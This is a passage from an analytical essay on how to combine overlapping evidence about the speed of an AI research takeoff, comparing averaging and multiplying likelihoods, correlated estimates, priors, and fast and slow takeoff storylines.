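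One of the efficiency estimates that Tadepalli uses is less dependent on the other evidence than the rest. It uses the prices of models that anyone can download to track the computing power needed to *run* a model that reaches a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, that requirement fell by a factor of 3.2 a year. The estimate doesn't use training compute, and because the score is fixed, a bend in the capability scale would not affect it. It is also closer to the quantity that determines how many automated researchers a company can run. However, it is imprecise, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.8.

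### Jones's law in history and in AI research

Economic history shares almost no raw data with the AI streams, but researchers often interpret both with Jones's law. Erdil and colleagues used it to estimate research returns for chess programs and for the whole US economy. If the law exaggerates how much very large numbers of researchers can achieve by working in parallel, explosions projected from past research productivity and from AI data would both be too fast.

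The strength of this dependence varies with how an analyst uses the history. The world economy's growth rate rose greatly after farming spread and again with industry, whether or not Jones's law is true. An analyst who uses only the size and frequency of past accelerations therefore avoids most of the shared error, but using the history to estimate r, or fitting a curve that reaches infinity, reintroduces that error.

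Tadepalli's capability return has a less obvious link to economic data, but an error in that data would change little. The return depends on the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, which nobody has measured well. Tadepalli's value of 0.61 comes from GATE, and comparable models use values from 0.5 to 0.67, based on how easily capital replaces labour in the whole economy. Across that range, the capability return goes from about 2.7 to 4.1, which is well above the tighter limit, the efficiency return of 1.07.

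### Company reports and their readers

A few companies supply data to almost every stream except economic history. Estimates of r use OpenAI's staff numbers, the trend in pretraining loss comes from OpenAI's own record, and METR's assessment of Anthropic uses Anthropic's scores. The companies also decide what to publish. If they are more willing to release results that make their progress look fast, they bias the trends, the measured speed-ups and the forecasts of everyone who reads those results in the same direction.

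METR's headline finding about Anthropic relies mainly on a version of the ECI, so it belongs largely with the capability trends and can't serve as an independent check on that index. Timed trials, staff surveys and counts of merged code have many faults, but a distorted benchmark scale doesn't affect them.

Company measurements also affect the feedback models, but their effects partly offset each other. Tadepalli assumes that AI supplied little of the research effort during the years covered by the data, so that growth in staff is a fair measure of growth in effort. If AI tools had instead raised each researcher's output by 30% a year, total effort would have grown at a rate of 1.12 rather than 0.86, and r would fall from 1.07 to 0.82. Evidence that AI already helps a great deal therefore implies a faster start to takeoff but weaker acceleration afterwards. An analyst who uses a high speed-up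 for the starting pace but leaves r unchanged counts only the effect that favours a fast takeoff.

Expert forecasts overlap with all of this evidence. *Combining Overlapping Information*, a study in management science, analyses a decision maker whose advisers give dependent opinions because the advisers share information. Surveys about AI takeoff rarely record which papers or internal results respondents relied on, so an analyst can't remove the overlap afterwards.

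### Economic history and direct measurements

Economic history and direct measurements of research speed are the pair of streams most likely to be independent. Cooke and Wielicki treated the errors of two satellite systems as uncorrelated because the systems had almost no technology in common and very different calibration problems. By that standard, estimates of ancient populations and timed trials of programmers are about as separate as two sources can be. METR would have no reason to revise its trials if the population figures for 10,000 BC proved worthless, and Kremer's results would be unaffected if Anthropic's staff had exaggerated how much AI helps them.

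The claim holds for errors in the data, but a likelihood also depends on how the analyst interprets the data. Annan and Hargreaves make the same distinction for climate, where observational errors are generally independent but modelling assumptions may not be. If an analyst uses Jones's law with a constant r to convert both sources into a number of years, the two estimates share any error that comes from that assumption.

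Combining company measurements with historical evidence also adds less than their independence suggests. Company measurements are mainly evidence about the starting pace, and history is mainly evidence about later acceleration, so neither can be used to check the other for mistakes. A modest speed-up today is compatible with any historical pattern, so the two don't corroborate each other just because they don't conflict.

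### Which likelihoods to multiply

Climate scientists have tried two ways of combining overlapping estimates. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities* (2020) reviews the statistical relationships that Sherwood and colleagues left out of their main calculation. It reports that Bretherton and Caldwell used both methods in the same year. In one, they kept all the estimates and included the correlations between them. In the other, they kept only the estimates they regarded as confirmed and treated those as uncorrelated.

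Including the correlations is better in principle, but there has been only one AI industry, so we would have to guess the correlations between AI streams. Climate scientists can estimate theirs from a large collection of climate models, and even then the estimates overlapped so much that Bretherton and Caldwell needed an extra mathematical constraint to keep the results stable. Reducing the number of streams is more practical, and the dependence found above suggests the following division.

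| Evidence | Suggested use |
|---|---|
| Scaling laws, training compute, capability indices, time horizons, efficiency, and values of r based on them | One joint likelihood |
| Timed trials, staff surveys and records of work | A separate likelihood for the starting pace |
| Economic history | A broad prior on how much growth can accelerate |
| Expert forecasts | Priors on inputs that other data don't cover |

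This leaves two likelihoods instead of one for each of the five streams. It also separates METR's index-based result for Anthropic, which goes into the joint likelihood, from evidence about how long work takes.

Even these two likelihoods are not fully independent, because the AI trends and the company measurements both come from years in which companies were adding chips as well as researchers. If progress depended on those extra chips more than analysts think, r, the recent trend and the measured speed-up are all too high for a takeoff with a fixed stock of chips. A leave-one-out test would not reveal this error, because both likelihoods share it. Sherwood and colleagues had a similar concern about aerosols and ice-age dust. Adapting the method of Annan and Hargreaves, they repeated the calculation with the two errors fully linked, first in one direction and then in the other, and the result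 changed only modestly. An AI assessment could do the same with the effect of growing compute, though there is less reason to expect a modest change.

### Data that would be more independent

The most useful new evidence would remove that shared condition. An AI company could give several research teams the same fixed amount of computing power for six months, allow some of them far more AI labour than others, and compare the improvements they find. This would measure what extra research effort achieves when computing power doesn't increase. Testing the improvements at several model sizes would show whether the results hold beyond small experiments.

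Anthropic already has data that could replace METR's tasks in the capability return. Its researchers have divided its model research into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI has automated it. It has published only totals. If it released and regularly updated the categories and ratings, others could calculate directly how fast the human share of the work is shrinking. The ratings would still come from a company with an interest in the answer, so an outside evaluator should check a sample.

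Estimating efficiency gains requires a similar data release. Tadepalli thinks the most valuable addition would be better data on how quickly the cost of running leading models at a fixed level of performance falls, and on how research effort affects that rate. Prices of downloadable models are a rough substitute, but the companies could measure the rate directly.

For capability trends, Epoch AI says the main limitation is a lack of benchmarks that cover a wide enough range of models, especially outside programming and mathematics. Researchers could write one set of tasks, from very easy to far beyond current systems, and run every major model since 2022 on it under the same conditions. A bend in the resulting trend could not then come from a change of tests. They should keep the tasks private, since companies would otherwise train for them, and include work that a computer can't simply check,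 such as choosing between research proposals.

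## What a combined calculation gives

Forecasters have long combined different kinds of evidence about AI, by averaging rival estimates or by feeding several kinds of data into one model. None of the best-known forecasts multiplies likelihoods as the climate scientists did, and no published assessment of takeoff speed appears to do so either. Averaging and multiplying can give very different ranges from the same two studies, so forecasters need to justify which method they use.

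### How existing forecasts join their evidence

| Forecast | What it estimates | How it joins the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's biological anchors (2020) | Date of transformative AI | Weighted average of six estimates |
| Takeoff forecast for the AI 2027 scenario (2025) | Years from a superhuman coder to superintelligence | One chain of inputs |
| AI Futures Model (2025, updated 2026) | Date of an automated coder, and the years after it | Weighted average of three methods for the date, one model for the years after |
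| GATE (2025) | Automation and economic growth | One model |

Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The six estimates, or anchors, included the computation in one human lifetime (about 10²⁴ operations) and in all of evolution (about 10⁴¹). Cotra gave each anchor a weight between 5% and 30%, which led to a median arrival date of about 2050. Averaging suited the problem because the anchors were competing guesses, and at most one could be right. The calculation covered when such an AI would arrive, but not how fast AI would improve afterwards.

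AI 2027 is a detailed story of the near future by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In its takeoff forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland divided human research time by AI's speed-up, and nothing else in the calculation can correct a mistake in either number. The story's one-year takeoff isn't independent evidence for the forecast. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview for a podcast about AI safety research, Lifland said the forecast helped space out the story's milestones but mainly set out the group's reasoning. Making the story's takeoff twice as fast or twice as slow would have taken a lot of rewriting, so the group changed little.

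GATE, Epoch AI's model, connects investment in chips, progress in AI, the share of tasks AI can do and economic growth. If two studies disagree about an input such as r, the user has to choose a value or a range before running the model. GATE then calculates what that choice implies for growth, but it doesn't provide a way to weigh one study against the other.

The AI Futures Model comes closest to combining separate streams of evidence. It forecasts an *automated coder*, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding. The original version set the date using METR's time horizons. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that this date was fragile, because the parameter for whether the time horizon grows faster than exponentially could move it from 2028 to 2049.

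The group also weighed evidence informally. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) moved the median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, citing newer time horizons, progress relative to AI 2027, and company researchers who still expected automation soon. Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was one of the new data points, and the model also helped to justify a faster doubling time and led Kokotajlo to lower the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. These are different inputs, but a formal calculation would have had to check that it wasn't counting evidence from one model several times.

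In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added two more ways to estimate when an automated coder will arrive (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The other, which they trusted most, extrapolates how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo put the current speed-up at a factor of 2, expected the excess over 1 to double every five months, and thought an automated coder would correspond to a factor of 20. On these estimates, the excess grows from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of about May 2028.

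Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same answer "independently", and became slightly more confident as a result. A weighted average doesn't justify this, because averaging three identical distributions returns the same distribution. The extra confidence makes sense only if the methods' errors are independent, which is what multiplying the distributions would assume. But the same person guessed the parameters for all three methods, and the methods share a forecast of how fast effective compute will grow. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the forecasters tried not to look at results while choosing parameters, but acknowledged that they might have been biased towards their existing views.

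All three methods help date the start of takeoff. The group relies on one model to estimate how long takeoff lasts, and in that model AI's skill at choosing research directions matters most. Lifland said on AXRP that there was essentially no public research on how quickly this skill grows as models become more capable. By August the three forecasters had set the parameter for this growth at 2.3, 2.7 and 3, and two of them had drawn on the same unpublished test.

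They also changed the model to include the time needed to train a new AI with each round of software improvements. This made takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. Halstead then made two adjustments by hand. The first set a minimum takeoff time of six months in a quarter of the simulations, to allow for unknown steps that can't run in parallel. The second capped takeoff at two, five or ten years in three quarters of the simulations, because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip research and production. Both are reasonable guesses, but they directly set the ends of the range, so those ends depend partly on judgment.

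Subtracting one published median date from another can also give a misleading takeoff speed. Lifland's median dates were about 2032 for an automated coder and 2036 for superintelligence, which are four years apart, but the median forecast for the time between them was two years. Both forecasts have long tails of late dates, so the difference between their medians need not equal the median interval. Lifland also gave a 20% chance that the interval would exceed about ten years.

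Comparisons with AI 2027 show how much an informal combination can depend on the newest evidence. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, the scenario's one-year takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By August they put the pace at 70–90%. After METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution to progress was five months ahead of the scenario, and they moved their forecasts sharply earlier. Progress can be behind the scenario on most measures and ahead on one, but METR's figure is uncertain and is partly based on capability scores and company evidence already in the model. To multiply likelihoods, the forecasters would have had to state how much more probable METR's finding was under an early date than under a late one.

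### Averaging and multiplying

Suppose two studies estimate r at 0.7 and 1.5, each with a log standard deviation of 0.3. That means the true value should be within a factor of about 1.35 of a study's estimate roughly two-thirds of the time.

Multiplying the two distributions treats the studies as noisy measurements of the same r with unrelated errors. The result is centred on the geometric mean of the two estimates, 1.02, and the log standard deviation falls to 0.3/√2 = 0.21. Averaging them gives each study's distribution half of the probability. The variance then includes the distance between the two estimates as well as each study's own error, so the log standard deviation is √(0.3² + 0.38²), or about 0.48. A random-effects analysis, which Marvel and Webb recommend for pooling climate studies, gives a result between these two.

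| Method | Centre | Log standard deviation | 95% range | Probability that r is above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying | 1.02 | 0.21 | 0.68–1.55 | 55% |
| Random effects | 1.02 | 0.38 | 0.49–2.16 | 53% |
| Averaging | 1.02 | 0.48 | 0.43–2.46 | 51% |

The width of the range that multiplying gives does not depend on how much the two studies disagree. It would be just as narrow if both had reported 1.02. Yet if the stated errors were right and unrelated, two studies would differ this much only about 7% of the time, which is a reason to suspect that they measure different things or understate their errors. A random-effects calculation allows for either possibility by adding an extra error term, but two studies are far too few to show how large that term should be.

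Averaging has the opposite weakness, because the result doesn't narrow when studies agree. If ten careful, unrelated studies all reported 1.02, averaging them would give a range no narrower than any one study's. Multiplying is therefore right for repeated measurements of one quantity, while averaging is right for rival assumptions of which only one can hold. Much of the disagreement about r comes from rival assumptions about what counts as efficiency and whether to include gains that need ever more chips.

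Multiplying also gives more weight to a study that reports a smaller error, whether or not the smaller error is justified. If the study reporting 1.5 had given a log standard deviation of 0.15 instead of 0.3, the probability that r is above 1 would rise from 55% to 97% with multiplying, but only from 51% to 56% with averaging.

Tadepalli faced this problem when combining four estimates of efficiency growth. One had no published margin of error, so Tadepalli used fixed weights instead of weighting by precision. The estimate based on the cost of running models got half the weight, and the other three got a sixth each. The result has a log standard deviation of 0.40, which leaves out the disagreement between the studies. Averaging the full distributions with the same weights includes that disagreement and gives a log standard deviation of about 1.0.

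The probability that the efficiency return exceeds 1 rises only from 56% to about 57%, even though the range for the return more than doubles in width on a log scale. The probability changes little because two effects nearly cancel. The full average places a sixth of the probability far below 1, where the lowest estimate lies, but that estimate no longer pulls down the centre of the others.

### Three correlated estimates

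The following calculation is illustrative, because nobody has measured the correlations it needs. It treats Tadepalli's efficiency return as lognormal, with a median of 1.07 and a log standard deviation σ of 0.44. Suppose three studies each produced this same estimate, and the errors of any two had a correlation of ρ. The earlier formula for averaging correlated estimates then gives a variance, on a log scale, of

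σ²(1 + 2ρ) / 3

Clemen and Winkler express the loss from correlation as an effective number of independent estimates. For n equally good estimates it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Correlation ρ | Effective number of estimates | 95% range for r | Probability that r is above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.65–1.76 | 61% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.53–2.16 | 57% |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 0.47–2.46 | 56% |

Combining three unrelated estimates would narrow the range for r considerably, but if their correlation were 0.9, the range would be barely narrower than with one estimate. Either way, the probability that r is above 1 stays between 56% and 61%, because the median is so close to 1 that narrowing the range removes values above and below 1 almost equally. If the median were 1.5, three unrelated estimates would raise the probability from 82% to 94%.

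With the median at 1.07, being 95% sure that r is above 1 would take about 115 independent estimates. If the estimates had a correlation of 0.5 with each other, no number of them would be enough. More studies of the same kind can't settle whether software progress would accelerate unless they move the median further from 1.

The prior matters more than the correlation. The probabilities in the table assume that every value of log r was equally likely beforehand. One could just as well start with a flat prior on r itself, or on 1/r, which is how many times research effort must double for efficiency to double once. With a correlation of 0.5, these are the results:

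| Flat prior on | Probability that r is above 1 |
|---|---|
| r | 71% |
| log r | 57% |
| 1/r | 43% |

Each of these priors seems neutral, but they give different answers about which side of the threshold is more likely. Climate scientists had the same problem with flat priors on S and λ.

An analyst who bases the prior on other fields still has to choose where to centre it. Suppose the prior has a log standard deviation of 0.9. Centring it on 1.4, the typical value for the seven fields compared earlier, gives a 62% probability that r is above 1. Centring it on 0.3, roughly the value for the whole US economy, gives 37%. The analyst would have to defend either choice, because the economy is a poor guide to software for reasons already given, and the seven fields include image recognition, which also supplies some of the direct estimates.

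Underestimating the studies' errors can make the combined range as misleadingly narrow as missing a correlation between them. If the true log standard deviation of each study were 0.66 instead of 0.44, the 95% range from three unrelated studies would be 0.51–2.26 instead of 0.65–1.76. With the standard deviation still at 0.44, a correlation of about 0.6 between the studies would widen the range by the same amount.

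### From r to years

The formula for T converts values of r into the time software takes to become a thousand times as efficient. The next table uses the distribution for a correlation of 0.5 and a flat prior on log r. It sets β to 1, holds r and the stock of chips constant, and ignores the time needed to train each model.

| Pace at full automation | r needed for under six months | Probability | r needed for over twenty years | Probability |
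|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency triples every year | Above 2.8 | Under 1% | Below 0.71 | 13% |
| Efficiency doubles every month | Above 1.16 | 41% | Below 0.31 | Under 1% |

The same evidence about r therefore gives either almost no chance or a large chance of a takeoff lasting months, depending on the starting pace. The slower pace is roughly what the AI industry achieves now, and the faster one is at the upper end of what Eth and Davidson suggest for full automation. Both ends of the range are much less extreme at paces in between. If an assessment narrowed r but treated the starting pace as fixed, its bound would depend mostly on the pace it assumed.

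The 41% is too high as a forecast even if efficiency started out doubling every month. It leaves out training time, which alone made takeoff slower in the AI Futures Model, and a thousandfold gain in efficiency may not be enough to reach superintelligence. The 13% assumes that nobody adds chips for twenty years, which is unlikely while AI companies are competing to build data centres.

### Storylines for a fast and a slow takeoff

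A reader who doesn't trust these probabilities can ask what would have to be true for takeoff to be extremely fast or slow. The table applies the climate scientists' storyline approach to the time from a superhuman coder to superintelligence, assuming no law or agreement slows progress.

| Evidence | For a takeoff of under six months | For a takeoff of over twenty years |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback models | r stays above 1 for most of the gain, or software progress starts so fast that it can afford to slow down | r falls well below 1 early on, and better chips and a richer economy don't make up for it |
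| AI trends | Most of the past gain in efficiency would have happened without ever larger training runs | Growth in computing power drove most past progress, and that growth nearly stops |
| Company measurements | Today's modest speed-up turns into a many-fold one when AI takes over the last research tasks | Those last tasks resist automation for years, or AI researchers cost too much to run in large numbers |
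| Training and experiments | Companies can improve models within weeks and learn most of what they need from small experiments | Each advance needs long training runs and experiments near the size of the best model |
| Economic history | AI research avoids the bottlenecks that kept growth steady in the twentieth century | Automated researchers fail to restore the feedback loop that once accelerated growth |
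| Expert forecasts | Surveyed AI researchers are far too slow in their expectations | The AI Futures forecasters are far too fast in theirs |

Training time is the strongest evidence against a takeoff of under six months, unless companies can shorten their training runs or make progress mostly by improving existing models. Efficiency returns close to 1 are also evidence against it, though weaker if progress starts very fast. Current company measurements are weaker evidence because a fast takeoff depends on what happens once AI can do the most important parts of model training by itself.

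Anyone arguing for the slow storyline has to explain why several other sources of progress would fail along with software. The simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues reached a singularity within six years with little automation outside software research. Halstead similarly thought that allowing for automated chip research would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely. Neither is a measurement, but both would have to be wrong for takeoff to be long, and the most likely reason is a late start. Lifland expects growth in computing power and research staff to slow a lot in the 2030s if AI has not automated research by then, so a later takeoff would have less growth in chips to support it.

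The conditions in each column are more likely to hold together than the number of rows suggests, because a single cause could make several of them true. If past progress depended on growing computing power more than analysts think, much of the slow column could hold at once. In the fast column, an AI far better than any person at choosing experiments could raise the starting pace, keep r high and reduce the need for large experiments.

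Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use AI forecasts as defence planners use scenarios, preparing for those that are plausible and serious without waiting to agree on their probabilities. They also want concrete triggers for reassessment, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research. Either trigger would be evidence that takeoff was closer, but not of whether it would follow the fast or the slow storyline. If training cycles shrank from months to weeks, that would be evidence for the fast one. If efficiency gains slowed while AI did a growing share of the research, that would be evidence for the slow one, provided companies had not held back deliberately.
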